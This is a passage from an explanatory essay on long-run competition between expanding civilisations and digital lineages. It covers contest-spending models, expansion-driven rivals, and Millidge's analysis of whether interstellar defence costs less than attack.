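Good values can also rule out effective strategies, because a civilisation that refuses to lie, enslave others or create suffering has fewer options than one that will do anything. Humans who want to protect their own bodies must defend something fragile, whereas a software lineage can keep backups. The size of these handicaps depends on the situation, and some rivals have their own.

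### Races that agreement can end

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that people often confuse races in which every party would be better off if they all slowed down with races in which a rival values the race itself, though agreement can solve only the first problem.

In a common economic model of contests, two lineages race for a star system worth 100 units of energy to each, and each lineage's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If each tries to do as well as it can, both spend 25 units, which together is half the system's value. With ten lineages, the total rises to 90 units. They would all do better by drawing lots and spending nothing. This is true whatever the winner wants to do with the energy, because it can do more with the energy it saves.

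Now suppose one of two lineages cares only about reaching new systems and uses 100 units of energy competing for this one, which is as much as the system contains. The other lineage's best response is to use none, because any energy it used would be worth more than the improvement in its chance of winning. The expander therefore gets the system. It would not agree to draw lots instead, since it has no use for the saved energy except further expansion. It might give up one system in return for a faster route to several others, but it would not agree to slow down overall.

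Carlsmith thinks the only general answer is to prevent such rivals from arising or becoming powerful. That requires controlling what minds people create and how far they may expand, which carries the same risk of tyranny or stagnation as any authority strong enough to limit copying. He adds that a future full of expanders might be less bleak than it sounds, because they would need great intelligence to build starships and solve new problems, and such minds might be conscious.

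The likelihood of such rivals depends partly on the length of the jumps, because shorter jumps mean more generations of colonists. Over thousands of generations, selection could turn ordinary colonists into something close to Locusts. If expansion took only two or three generations, Locusts would be rare unless somebody launched them at the start, which a government could try to prevent while it could still reach every launch site.

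### Whether defence costs less than attack

Even a group determined to expand poses a limited threat if it cannot take what others have already claimed. Millidge (2025) considers a war between two civilisations, one in the Milky Way and the other in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Each uses all the stars in its galaxy and has the best technology physics allows.

Lasers would give no warning. A galaxy's worth of lasers, all focused on one spot at full power, could blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attackers would see their target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict where a star would be after that time, but not a habitat that kept changing course at random. A cautious civilisation would therefore move its people and industry away from stars, even though this would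 make them somewhat less efficient.

Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they travel more slowly than light, so the defender may see them coming. If the defender spots the launch, the warning time is the difference between the projectile's journey time and light's:

| Distance | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars at its closest | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
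| Nearest star | 5.6 months | 15 days |
| 100 light-years | 11 years | 1 year |
| Andromeda | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

A defender can use a laser to blind a projectile's sensors and push it slightly off course, so that it probably misses and flies on through empty space. Millidge argues that this takes far less energy than launching the projectile. Invading ships are at an even greater disadvantage because they have to carry fuel for slowing down, and their exhaust would reveal their position for thousands of years. He concludes that conquering a prepared galaxy would probably not be worth the resources it took.

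*Xenology* takes the opposite view, that attacking requires fairly little energy. Both claims can be true if destroying a fixed target requires little energy but capturing a defended one requires a lot, and Hanson's 2008 essay allows for this. Sandberg adds that defenders could burn their own resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a net loss. This would deter an attacker who wanted the resources, but not one who wanted the defenders gone or needed only to stop them from claiming the next star.

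A lineage that grows slowly can keep whatever it reaches first if defence takes few resources, even if expanders take most of the unclaimed stars. If attack takes few resources, the slow lineage has to put as much into weapons as the expanders do or lose what it has, so growing slowly is no safer in space than in a crowded data centre.

Easy defence would also make early decisions very hard to reverse. Rob Wiblin of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, discussing Millidge's analysis, argues that whoever settles a galaxy first would probably keep it, so a land grab lasting a few million years might determine who held most of the universe's resources. If the owners of a well-defended galaxy were cruel, outsiders could do little about it. Wiblin also stresses that only mature civilisations would have these defences, and that one still living on a single planet, in a predictable orbit, would be an easy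 target.

Some weapons might make secure borders irrelevant. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* warns of disasters that could spread across a galaxy, such as runaway self-copying machines or a collapse of the vacuum of space into a different state. Nobody knows whether such a collapse is possible. But if 100,000 independent colonies each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so within a thousand years would be about 63%. Preventing this would require enforcing rules in every colony, which is hardest at the distances that make defence easy.

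Distance gives digital populations the least protection in the places where they are most likely to compete. Between Earth and Mars, a defender might have seconds to react, and a software attack could travel as fast as any radio message. Two lineages that share a data centre have no distance between them, so they would still have to rely on rules, ownership or restraint, even if many stars were unclaimed.
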